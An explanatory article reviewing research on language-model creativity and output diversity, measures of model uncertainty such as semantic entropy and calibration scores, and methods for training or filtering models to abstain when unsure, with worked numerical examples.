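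Their main measure was the Divergent Association Task, which asks for ten nouns that are as unrelated as possible. The score is the average distance in meaning between the first seven valid words, measured with embeddings. All six models improved, by up to 14 percentile points on a scale based on human scores. In a separate study with 720 participants, people also judged the modified models' game-show challenges and new uses for everyday objects to be more original. One highly rated suggestion was to hollow out a book and turn it into a giant marimba. But people found the new uses for objects less useful.

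Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell by an average of 3.13 percentage points. Schapiro and colleagues then tried to protect the models' knowledge by leaving alone any weight important for a sample of 20 MMLU questions. Accuracy fell by another 0.71 points, even though they were changing only about half as many weights. They conclude that divergent thinking and factual reasoning are entangled in the weights, but say this could be an artefact of how they score importance.

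That caution is warranted. Twenty questions are a small sample for identifying the weights a model relies on in a broad exam, and enlarging an equal number of randomly chosen weights might also lower accuracy. The exam also requires the model to pick an option every time, so it tests knowledge and reasoning but not whether a model presents guesses as facts in its own writing.

The two attempts to locate creativity inside models also produced different results. On average, applying the *CreativityNeuro* changes to only the later half of the layers reproduced the full gain on the noun task, whereas Mohor's classifiers pointed to the early layers. One team changed weights and scored lists of nouns, while the other recorded activity during programming, so they may have found different things that both call creativity.

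High scores on the noun task don't guarantee ideas that people find original, either. Schapiro's team compared their method with activation steering, which doesn't change the model's weights. The two methods scored almost the same on the nouns, at the 93.9th and 94.1st percentiles on average, but activation steering didn't reliably improve people's ratings of longer answers.

### Variety lost in post-training

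The effects of DoLa look small compared with what can happen during post-training, when developers turn a base model into an assistant. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed this process in Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released a version from every stage. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured the average distance in meaning between them. This distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in Think, the version that writes out its reasoning, and to 0.11 in Instruct, which answers directly.

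The timing of the loss varied with the training data. Think first trained on example answers from two other models, which removed 62% of the base model's variety. Instruct's examples came from a wider range of sources, and after this stage its variety was 38% below the base model's. Instruct then lost another 23% in training on preferences between pairs of answers, while Think lost only 4% in that stage. Models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning (training by reward) kept 93%. Narrow example data therefore looks like a major cause, although the comparison is imperfect because Instruct started from a version of Think that had already lost variety.

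Some of the lost variety was mistakes. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Think was right 93% of the time on a single attempt and the base model 56%, but with 16 attempts, all the models solved between 94% and 97% of the problems. To separate the removal of errors from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues also measured variety among correct answers alone. On a test of following instructions, 83% of the loss remained, so the correct answers had become much more alike. On a test of short programs, only 38% remained, so most of the lost variety was among wrong programs.

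In fiction, quality improved but variety fell. A language model acting as judge preferred stories by Think and Instruct to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons, but the distance in meaning between stories fell from 0.54 to about 0.20. A measure of varied wording nevertheless rose from 0.23 to 0.80 for Think. CS4's divergent score also counts word sequences, so it could rise even as a model's stories became more alike.

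Finished assistants also tend to repeat themselves and resemble each other. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended requests from more than 70 models. In 79% of cases, one model's responses to the same request had an average embedding similarity above 0.8, where identical texts score 1. Different models often gave similar responses too. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two Qwen models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

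Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that those similarity scores are hard to interpret. Jiang's team used responses to unrelated requests as a baseline, and these score only about 0.11. But two responses to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary even if their ideas differ, as when one metaphor compares time to a river and another compares it to a thief. In the reanalysis, such pairs typically scored about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after this correction.

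A direct count of ideas also shows repetition. Of 750 metaphors for time from 15 newer models, 80.5% compared it to a river. People have made the same comparison since antiquity, however, and neither team has a matched set of human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one in a small pilot study but suspected that a language model had written most of the submissions. It is well established that models repeat themselves, but not that their answers are less varied than those of the people who might use them.

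### What temperature changes

The program divides every token's score by the temperature before converting the scores into probabilities. In the earlier example with four tokens, doubling the temperature lowers the top token's probability from 64% to 45% and raises the bottom token's from 2% to 8%. The order of the tokens stays the same, and the change adds no information about which continuation is true. In a study by He and colleagues, raising the temperature of LLaMA 3-8B from 0.6 to 1.0 increased both the number of distinct correct answers and the error rate.

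Because temperature acts on one token at a time, the added randomness may change the wording without changing the idea. Jiang and colleagues raised the temperature to 2.0 and used min-p sampling, which drops tokens that are much less likely than the top one. 61% of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. This result doesn't rule out other remedies. Schaeffer's team points out that min-p sampling had shown no advantage in variety in its inventors' human evaluations. The test also combined high temperature with a filter, so it doesn't show the effect of high temperature alone.

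Lowering the temperature does not restrict a model to true statements, since the most probable answer may be wrong. A user who wants accurate background and unusual hypotheses in one reply can't get both from a single temperature setting.

### Asking for more variety

Changing the prompt can have a larger effect on variety than changing the sampler. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors on 12 topics. When they told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid what most language models would say, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses that a labelling model could classify. The estimated number of different ideas rose from 3.3 to about 4, but this change was not statistically significant. The labelling model also failed to classify many more of the new responses, so some of the apparent variety may come from metaphors that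 are hard to understand.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of the problem to the people whose ratings guide post-training. In 6,874 pairs of responses with equal ratings for correctness, raters tended to find the more typical response more helpful, where "typical" means that a base model gives it a higher probability. The researchers then worked out what training on such ratings does to equally good responses:

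new probability ∝ (base probability)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Here α is the strength of the raters' preference for typical text, and β is the strength of the penalty that keeps the model close to its base version. If α is twice β, then γ is 3, and two equally good jokes with base probabilities of 60% and 40% would end up at about 77% and 23% after training. Training has the same effect as a lower temperature applied to whole responses.

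Their remedy, verbalized sampling, is to ask the model for several responses and the probability of each, as in "Tell five jokes about coffee with their probabilities". The model then describes a range of possible jokes instead of giving only the most likely one. In creative writing, this made responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as those from a direct request, and recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety.

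The stated probabilities may not be why verbalized sampling helps. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with asking for all the answers in one list. When GPT-4o gave up to 100 answers to simple questions, it found about 93% of the accepted answers with the plain request and 87% when it also had to state probabilities. The 8-billion-parameter Llama found 92% with the plain request and 94% with probabilities. Developers can also try to preserve variety during training. *PRISM* (2026) lists recent methods that reward rare outcomes or differences in meaning.

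Zhang and colleagues report that verbalized sampling did not reduce factual accuracy on commonsense reasoning questions. This suggests that models can offer more variety without getting worse at questions with right answers. The test doesn't show how many falsehoods the additional responses contain when someone asks for ideas about a real subject. One version of the prompt limits responses to those with a probability below 0.10. For jokes, this just means unusual ones, but an unusual answer about a protein's location in the cell may well be wrong. The model's stated probability describes how often it would give a response, so a system can't treat it as confidence that the response is true.

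## How can a model's uncertainty be measured, and when does the measure fail?

Most measures of a model's uncertainty are based on how spread out its probabilities or answers are. A wide spread can mean that the model doesn't know the answer, but it can also come from a vague question or a request with many good answers.

*Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate problems because each needs a different response. If a question has one right answer and the model doesn't know it, the system should abstain or look up the answer. The question "Who won the championship in 2024?", an example from *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026), doesn't name the sport, so the system should ask which one the user means. A request to name an animal that lives in the desert has many right answers, so the system can give any of them with full confidence.

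Machine-learning researchers usually divide uncertainty into epistemic (from missing knowledge) and aleatoric (inherent in the task). Goloburda and colleagues point out that language doesn't fit this division well, because a follow-up question can clear up an ambiguity, and variety among good answers isn't noise.

### Five families of measures

The measures that need the least extra computation use the token probabilities the model already computes. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that exact wording. This product shrinks as answers get longer, so developers often average over the tokens instead. Perplexity is the exponential of the average of −ln p, where p is each token's probability, and it equals 1 when every token had a probability of 1. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the product is 0.24 and the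 perplexity is 1.60. These measures mix uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about phrasing. For example, a model that consistently gives the correct capital of France may still split its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris".

Token probabilities can also hide doubt. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes a small model that answered a multiple-choice question with "D" and gave that token almost all of its probability. Five samples of its answer were D, A, B, D and C. Five draws from the original probabilities would almost certainly all have been D, so the samples probably came from different settings, such as a higher temperature. The example therefore shows how much these measures depend on the sampling settings.

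Developers can instead ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This works even when customers can see only the model's text output, but the number depends on how they ask for it. A related method, P(True), shows a model several of its own answers, asks whether one of them is true, and uses the probability of the reply "True" as the confidence. Both methods are forms of self-checking because they use no outside information.

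A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's internal activations, using answers already marked right or wrong. A preprint that Highfield (2026) describes in *How Science Works* starts from uncertainty in the network's weights instead, but nobody has yet shown that its method detects a chatbot's hallucinations.

The remaining methods sample several answers to the same question and measure how much the answers agree. The best known is semantic entropy, which compares answers by meaning rather than wording.

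### Semantic entropy by hand

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) presented the standard version of the method. It was designed to detect what the researchers call confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with the random seed. When asked for the target of the cancer drug Sotorasib, a model may give KRAS G12C, the correct answer, on one attempt and KRAS G12D on the next.

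The system first samples several answers. Farquhar and colleagues used ten, at a temperature of 1. A language model then sorts the answers into clusters by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, as "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" do. The entropy of the clusters is

H = −Σ p ln p

where p is a cluster's share of the answers and the sum runs over all the clusters. Suppose a scientist asks where protein P sits in the cell, and the model gives three different locations in ten attempts:

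| Cluster | Share (p) | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|
| Mitochondria, 7 answers | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| Nucleus, 2 answers | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| Cell membrane, 1 answer | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 1.0 | 0.80 |

The semantic entropy is 0.80 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. If all ten answers had the same meaning, p would be 1 and the entropy 0. If all had different meanings, the entropy would be ln 10, or 2.30, the maximum for ten samples. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) divides by this maximum to get a score between 0 and 1, which turns 0.80 into about 0.35. To turn either number into a confidence, a developer has to check how often answers with similar scores have been right.

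This calculation only counts answers. Farquhar's team also used a version that weights each answer by its token probabilities, and the two performed about equally well.

The uncertainty score depends on how the answers are grouped by meaning. One model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice. The software treated these compatible answers as having different meanings, so it scored the question as uncertain.

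Longer texts need an extra step, because a model that writes a paragraph again may mention different facts. The team extracted 150 factual claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people and used a model to write questions that each claim would answer. They sampled three new answers to every question and averaged the entropy over each claim's questions. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

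### Scoring the measures

Researchers use several scores to judge a measure of uncertainty, and these can give conflicting results. In an invented example, a model answers 20 questions, ten with a confidence of 0.9 and ten with a confidence of 0.6. Eight of the first ten answers are right, and four of the second ten are right.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers at each confidence level. Here the gaps are 0.1 and 0.2, so the ECE is 0.15.

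AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A perfect measure scores 1 and a useless one 0.5. The 12 right answers and 8 wrong ones form 96 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 48 pairs, and 40 are ties, so the AUROC is (48 + 20)/96, or 0.71.

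The Brier score is the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer adds 0.01 to the total and a wrong one adds 0.81. The average over the 20 answers is 0.225.

| Confidence for the two groups | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 (original) | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.225 |
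| 0.8 and 0.4 (each group's real accuracy) | 0 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 (the overall accuracy) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

The last row is perfectly calibrated, but it can't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones. AUROC has the opposite weakness because it doesn't measure whether answers scored 0.9 are right 90% of the time.

Farquhar and colleagues reported an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy over 30 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed from exact wordings, 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for a probe. The probe did worse on questions from a different source than its training examples. Later results have been less consistent. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that semantic entropy scored between 0.55 and 0.75 on five of six sets of questions with the 4-billion-parameter version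 of Google's Gemma 3.

The calibration of stated confidence varies even more from task to task. In *BAS*, Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models, all from 2025 or earlier, to state their confidence in each answer. On MedQA, a multiple-choice medical exam, five of the six largest models had an expected calibration error (ECE) below 6%. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions with short answers, the 12 models' ECE ranged from 49.0% to 84.2%, because they were highly confident in answers that were mostly wrong.

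Recalibration reduces this error. A developer tests the model on questions with known answers, then replaces each stated confidence with the model's accuracy at that level. For GPT-4o-mini on SimpleQA, this cut the ECE from 88.6% to 3.6%. But the model answered only about 9% of these questions correctly, so the corrected confidence mostly showed that its answers were nearly always wrong.

Wu's team devised a score to measure this limited usefulness. A right answer given with confidence s earns s points, a wrong one earns s + ln(1 − s), and abstaining earns nothing. A single wrong answer at 0.99 therefore loses 3.6 points. Recalibration raised GPT-4o-mini's average from −3.86 to 0.001, which is hardly better than never answering. The score also distinguishes models with similar ECE. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 had an ECE of 68.1% and Mistral Medium 68.8%, but Llama scored −2.97 and Mistral −1.26,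 because Llama gave more of its wrong answers a confidence close to 1.

### Ten identical wrong answers

If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, its semantic entropy is 0, the same as for ten right answers. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged that their method doesn't detect consistent errors, such as misconceptions a model has learned from its training text. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, the model was wrong in nearly half of the cases where all its samples agreed.

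The benchmark TruthfulQA focuses on common misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) sampled five answers to each TruthfulQA question and found that semantic entropy averaged 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, with an AUROC of only 0.58. TruthfulQA was also the sixth set in the tests by Xu and colleagues, where semantic entropy scored 0.44, worse than chance. Probes scored between 0.77 and 0.92 in *The Confidence Manifold*, so the activations contained information about these errors that resampling didn't reveal. However, a developer needs answers marked right or wrong to train a probe, and the drop that Farquhar's team saw on unfamiliar questions could affect these probes too.

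Repeated errors also occur in programming. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) tested coding agents (models that edit and run software) several times on each of 50 tasks. Llama 4 failed consistently on 33 tasks and GPT-5 on 19, and the wrong fixes for a given task closely resembled one another. Comparing different models can expose some of these errors. When *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) pooled programs from more than one model, the share of problems with a dominant cluster of more than five programs fell to 6%. But models can share a mistake. In *Confident and Wrong*, at least three of the four models failed consistently on seven of the 50 tasks.

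The prompt can also create false agreement among samples. *Pigeonholing* (2026) placed wrong answers in the conversation before asking models each multiple-choice question 50 times. The models' answers became less varied, and many of their errors repeated the wrong answers they had been shown. Since every sample starts from the same prompt, resampling can't expose a mistake that the prompt introduced.

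Token probabilities offer some help, because a model may repeat a wrong answer while giving its wording a low probability, as *Evaluating Escalation Signals* points out. But *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) found that refusals such as "I don't know" have low entropy, just like confident correct answers. On questions about citations, wrong answers tended to have lower entropy than correct ones. The study concludes that citations need an external lookup. The nonexistent 2019 paper about protein P, for instance, could appear in all ten samples with high token probabilities.

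### Ten different good answers

If a user asks a model ten times for the opening of a story, all ten openings may differ in meaning. Their semantic entropy would then be 2.30, the maximum for ten answers, although none of them is false. Ten different guesses at one person's birthday would have the same entropy, and at least nine would be wrong.

Token probabilities have the same problem. If a model gives each of N equally good answers a probability of 1/N, the uncertainty score of any one answer is ln N, which is again 2.30 for ten answers.

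Goloburda and colleagues tested how much this matters with 539 questions, each in three versions. One version had a single right answer. Another accepted any of several, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third left out a necessary detail, so the only correct response was to ask for clarification. They ran 16 measures on five models and scored each measure on how well it picked out the responses to reject, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one.

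| Measure | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |

All 16 measures did worse when a question had several right answers. *MAQA* (2024) had already found a similar drop in AUROC. Stated confidence fell the furthest, although in principle it shouldn't be affected, because an answer is still right when others are too. It stayed competitive in GPT-4.1 but dropped sharply in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, so this may be a weakness of particular models.

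The study covered only question answering, but the measure works less well for creative work, where the number of good answers has no clear limit. A filter that rejects high semantic entropy would reject variety. If eight of ten metaphors for time compare it to a river and the other two each use a different image, the entropy is 0.64, whereas ten different metaphors score 2.30. With a cut-off of 1.0, the filter would keep the set full of clichés and discard the more inventive one. It would in effect suppress unusual output without testing it.

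*Epistemic Observability* warns that entropy thresholds set on factual questions don't carry over to brainstorming and creative writing, and advises developers to reset them with data from each field. No threshold would work for story openings, because there is no falsehood to detect. Semantic entropy is still usable for facts within creative work. If a hypothesis assumes that P is in the mitochondria, the system can turn that premise into a question with one right answer, as Farquhar's team did with the biographies, and compute the entropy for that question alone. The system must already know which statements are premises and which are inventions, because entropy alone doesn't show which is which.

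Ambiguous questions cause the opposite error. A model that always takes "the championship" to mean basketball will answer "the Boston Celtics" ten times out of ten and get an uncertainty score of 0, even if the user meant football. The models that Goloburda and colleagues tested almost never asked for clarification, and their uncertainty scores were lower on ambiguous questions than on clear questions they got wrong. *From Answers to Interpretations* recommends estimating ambiguity from the plausible readings of a question, before the model generates any answers. The spread of answers is a poor guide to ambiguity because different readings can lead to the same answer and equivalent readings can lead to different ones.

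### Withholding answers to meet a target

Xu and colleagues use conformal methods to turn an uncertainty score into a rule for withholding answers, with a statistical guarantee. The developer first chooses a coverage, the share of questions the system should answer. The model then answers a calibration set of questions with known answers, and the developer ranks the questions by uncertainty score. With 999 calibration questions and a target coverage of 50%, the threshold is the 500th lowest score. The system answers a new question only if its score is at or below the threshold, which happens with a probability between 50% and 50.1%.

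The share of given answers that are correct then has a lower bound, which for a large calibration set is approximately

(share of right answers kept × overall accuracy) / coverage

The guarantee's value depends on how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. For example, if a model is right on half of all questions and the score keeps 80% of its right answers at 50% coverage, the bound on the accuracy of the answers given is 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.5, or 80%. Out of 100 questions, the system gives 40 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and withholds 10 right answers and 40 wrong ones. A useless score would keep only half of the right answers, leaving accuracy at 50%, the same as without the filter.

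The guarantee also depends on an assumption called exchangeability, which means that the new question and the calibration questions could have come in any order with equal probability. In practice, future questions have to resemble the calibration set, so the guarantee for a threshold set on trivia does not hold for medical questions. The guarantee is an average, so a system that is right 80% of the time overall could be right 95% of the time about geography and 50% about chemistry. The bound also treats accuracy on the calibration set as the model's true accuracy, which is a rough approximation if the set is small.

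Xu and colleagues built a score from how a model's activations change between layers. With this score, an average of 75.0% of the answers given were correct across the six datasets, more than with any other score they tried. It also reached an AUROC of 0.86 on TruthfulQA. However, unlike semantic entropy, the score has to be developed on example questions. They used 80% of each dataset for this, so the results are weak evidence of how well the score would work on unfamiliar questions.

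Conformal methods can also remove individual claims from a longer text, as Mohri and Hashimoto proposed in 2024. For each calibration text, the developer finds the confidence threshold that removes every false claim, and then chooses a single threshold strict enough to do so for, say, 90% of the texts. The amount of text lost depends on how well the confidence score ranks true claims above false ones. If a draft has nine true claims and one false one, removing the false claim takes half the draft with it when four true claims score lower, but only a tenth when the false claim scores lowest. Xu and colleagues object that methods which judge claims by what a reference text implies may still pass incomplete or misleading responses.

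### Do models act on their own confidence?

A conformal rule applies a threshold from outside the model. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether models also apply an internal threshold. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 SimpleQA questions in multiple-choice form, recorded its token probabilities, and recalibrated these into confidence scores. They then asked the same questions with an option to abstain.

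GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Wrong answers fell from 36.3% of all questions to 13.4%, but right answers also fell, from 63.7% to 30.0%. The prompt encouraged abstention with a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. GPT-4o's confidence in the first round predicted where it would abstain in the second. The effect of confidence was about ten times as large as that of a question's difficulty or topic. The model was equally likely to abstain or answer when its confidence was about 77%.

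To test whether confidence causally affects abstention, the team used activation steering on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. They calculated the difference between its activations on questions where it strongly preferred an answer over abstaining and on questions where that preference was weak, then added or subtracted this difference on new questions. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions when they steered it towards low confidence and on 7.0% when they steered it towards high confidence. They attributed about two thirds of the effect to a shift of probability between answering and abstaining, and about a quarter to a change in how the model acted on a given level of confidence.

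This is direct evidence that the steered activations control abstention, but weaker evidence that confidence in an answer controls it. The team chose the steering direction using the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of the option to abstain. Without random sampling, Gemma abstains exactly when that gap is negative, so changing the gap is almost certain to change how often it abstains. The GPT-4o result avoids this circularity because the team measured confidence before giving the model the option to abstain, but it is only a correlation.

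Models also follow instructions about confidence thresholds only loosely. When told to answer only above a certain confidence, GPT-4o leaned towards caution. At a measured confidence of 80%, an instructed threshold of only about 46% was enough to make it abstain half the time. Stated confidence and token probabilities were only weakly correlated (0.3 to 0.4), and each helped to predict abstention in all four models analysed, even though stated confidence was worse than token probabilities at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. A model can therefore base its abstentions on confidence and still abstain on the wrong questions.

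In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models answerable and unanswerable questions. Just before the first word of each response, they compared the highest score among tokens that begin an answer with the highest among tokens that begin a phrase such as "I don't know". The difference separated the two kinds of question with an average AUROC of 0.811, but the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. Components in earlier layers strengthened the preference for answering, and those in later layers weakened it, often by too little. A small classifier trained on these components decided whether to answer 12.2 percentage points more accurately than the models' own preference, so the models contained information about unanswerable questions that they weren't fully using.

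## Can models be trained to say when they do not know?

Suppose a model's best guess at a question has a 10% chance of being right. On most benchmarks, a right answer scores one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. Guessing then scores 0.1 points on average, which is better than abstaining. This is true for any chance above zero, so developers who select models by score end up with models that guess. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining.

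Published rankings show the effect. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters of them wrong. It still has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which makes far fewer errors because it often abstains.

### A penalty for wrong answers

Some exams discourage guessing by deducting points for errors. Kalai and colleagues propose a version of this in which the question itself states a confidence threshold, t. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If p is the probability that the model's answer is right, the average score from answering is

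p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero when p(1 − t) is greater than (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. Answering therefore pays only when the model's chance of being right exceeds the threshold. For an answer with an 80% chance of being right, the rule works out as follows:

| Threshold (t) | Penalty for an error | Average score from answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | Answer |
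| 0.75 | 3 | 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.8 − 1.8 = −1.0 | Abstain |

The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives the penalty at a threshold of 0.75 as 2, which would correspond to a threshold of two thirds. The *Nature* version mostly uses an equivalent form, where a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and abstaining earns t.

The question has to state the confidence threshold because some errors do more harm than others. Kalai and colleagues contrast making up an expansion of an acronym with giving the wrong capacity for an elevator. No single level of caution suits both cases, and a model can't adjust its caution without information about the penalty for a wrong answer.

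Kalai and colleagues tested the idea on 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four models released in 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tried a simple safeguard, in which a model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. With the safeguard, GPT-5's right answers fell from 49% of all questions to 42%, and its wrong answers fell from about 44% to about 14%, as calculated from the published scores. This would be a step backwards in a ranking based on accuracy, but with a penalty of 1 for each error, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.28.

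Even without the safeguard, stating the rule raised GPT-5's score at that penalty from 0.05 to 0.18. All four models abstained more often as the threshold rose, but not often enough. Without the safeguard, each scored below zero at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, which is worse than it would have scored by answering "I don't know" to every question.

### Training a model to state its confidence

Developers can also build the cost of errors into training. Reinforcement learning for reasoning models usually rewards only a correct final answer, so it encourages guessing just as the benchmarks do. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), has the model give an answer together with a confidence, q, and subtracts the Brier score of that confidence:

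reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, a wrong one at 90% loses 0.81, and a wrong one at 10% loses 0.01.

If an answer has a probability p of being right, the model's average reward is highest when its stated confidence q equals p, and that reward is p². Since p² grows with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A logarithmic penalty for bad calibration doesn't guarantee this. With that penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would get an average reward of 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, even with a stated confidence of 50%. The model would do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero, for a reward of 0. The Brier penalty rules this out because it is never larger than 1.

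Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the examples so that the model would often lack evidence. They compared the resulting model with one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, both on the same task and on six other sets of questions.

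| | Accuracy, same task | Calibration error, same task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR almost eliminated calibration error on the task it trained for, and accuracy barely changed. On unfamiliar tasks, it halved the calibration error left by ordinary training, but stated confidence still differed from accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points. When the team showed the model 500 worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty before training it on maths problems, calibration improved further, but accuracy on other subjects dropped significantly. They suspect the model forgot some of what it knew.

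All of these tests use questions with checkable answers, so they can't show how RLCR affects stories or hypotheses. RLCR also doesn't teach a model to abstain. A model that guesses an unknown birthday and reports near-zero confidence gets about the same reward as it would for not answering, and someone else has to decide what to do with the reported confidence.

### Training a model to abstain

Other methods reward abstention directly. TruthRL gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error, the same scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues give for a confidence threshold of 0.5. The usual alternative is an external filter that withholds low-confidence answers.

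Error rates are hard to compare when a trained model and an external filter answer different shares of questions. A model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right has a lower error rate than one that answers 80% and gets 90% right, but the second model might do just as well on its own most confident 5%. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore set the external filter to let through answers to the same share of questions as the trained model answered. They then separated the errors avoided by correcting answers from those avoided by withholding them. For example, a model might at first get 40 of 100 questions wrong. If training corrects five of these and the model abstains on 30 questions, including 24 it would have got wrong, 11 errors remain among 70 answers, or 16%. An external filter that withheld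 the same number of right and wrong answers but corrected none would leave 16 errors, or 23%.

This is close to what the team found with three open models on three sets of factual questions. The original model had wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL's models declined, compared with 84.6% of those declined by a filter based on semantic entropy. TruthRL's advantage came from answering better. So the researchers trained the models for accuracy alone and added a filter based on a probe of their internal activations. At the same coverage, this combination's error rate among answers was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's. The lead was narrow, and the combination did better in only 17 of 27 comparisons. But a developer can change the filter's threshold at any time, while TruthRL's coverage hardly changed even when the team retrained it with different rewards for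 abstaining.

In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared similar options using Qwen3-14B. Their selector, which judges whether an answer is correct, is a second copy of the model with a small set of added weights, trained on 8,000 answers marked right or wrong. The shares below are calculated from the coverage and error rates they report for 2,000 trivia questions, averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85.

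| System | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, threshold stated in the prompt | 45.3% | 34.1% | 20.6% |
| Best version trained by reinforcement learning | 21.5% | 6.1% | 72.4% |
| Original model with a calibrated confidence filter | 15.6% | 4.6% | 79.8% |
| Original model with the trained selector | 26.4% | 4.5% | 69.1% |

The selector let through about as many wrong answers as the confidence filter and two thirds more right ones. The reinforcement-learning results varied so much between training runs that Terven and colleagues could not tell which variant was better. On a second set of questions, NQ-Open, the selector still beat the filter on average, but both scored below a system that always abstains. This may be partly because the grading required an exact match with a listed answer. When one annotator reviewed a sample with help from ChatGPT, 40 of the 62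 answers marked wrong turned out to be right. The sample was not random, so it can't be used to estimate the overall grading error. The selector still led on trivia after the corrections.

All of these rewards need an answer key, which a biography or a literature review doesn't have. The binary retrieval-augmented reward, proposed in 2025, uses retrieved documents instead. During training, a program compares the model's output with the documents, and the model earns the reward only if the whole output passes. Adding a claim with a 60% chance of passing therefore cuts the chance of any reward by two fifths. This strongly discourages doubtful claims, whereas a reward for the share of correct claims would let the model offset a doubtful claim with several safe ones. On its own, however, the binary reward also favours short texts that say little. A new hypothesis is hard to score with any reward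 based on retrieved documents, because they may neither support nor contradict it.

### Do models follow a stated threshold?

Kalai and colleagues call a model behaviourally calibrated if, at every stated threshold, it answers when its chance of being right is above the threshold and abstains otherwise. Wu, Liu and colleagues tried to train this behaviour in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Moon (2026) reports in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that the trained models' decisions to answer or abstain did not change with the threshold in the prompt, although applying a threshold to their confidence afterwards improved the score.

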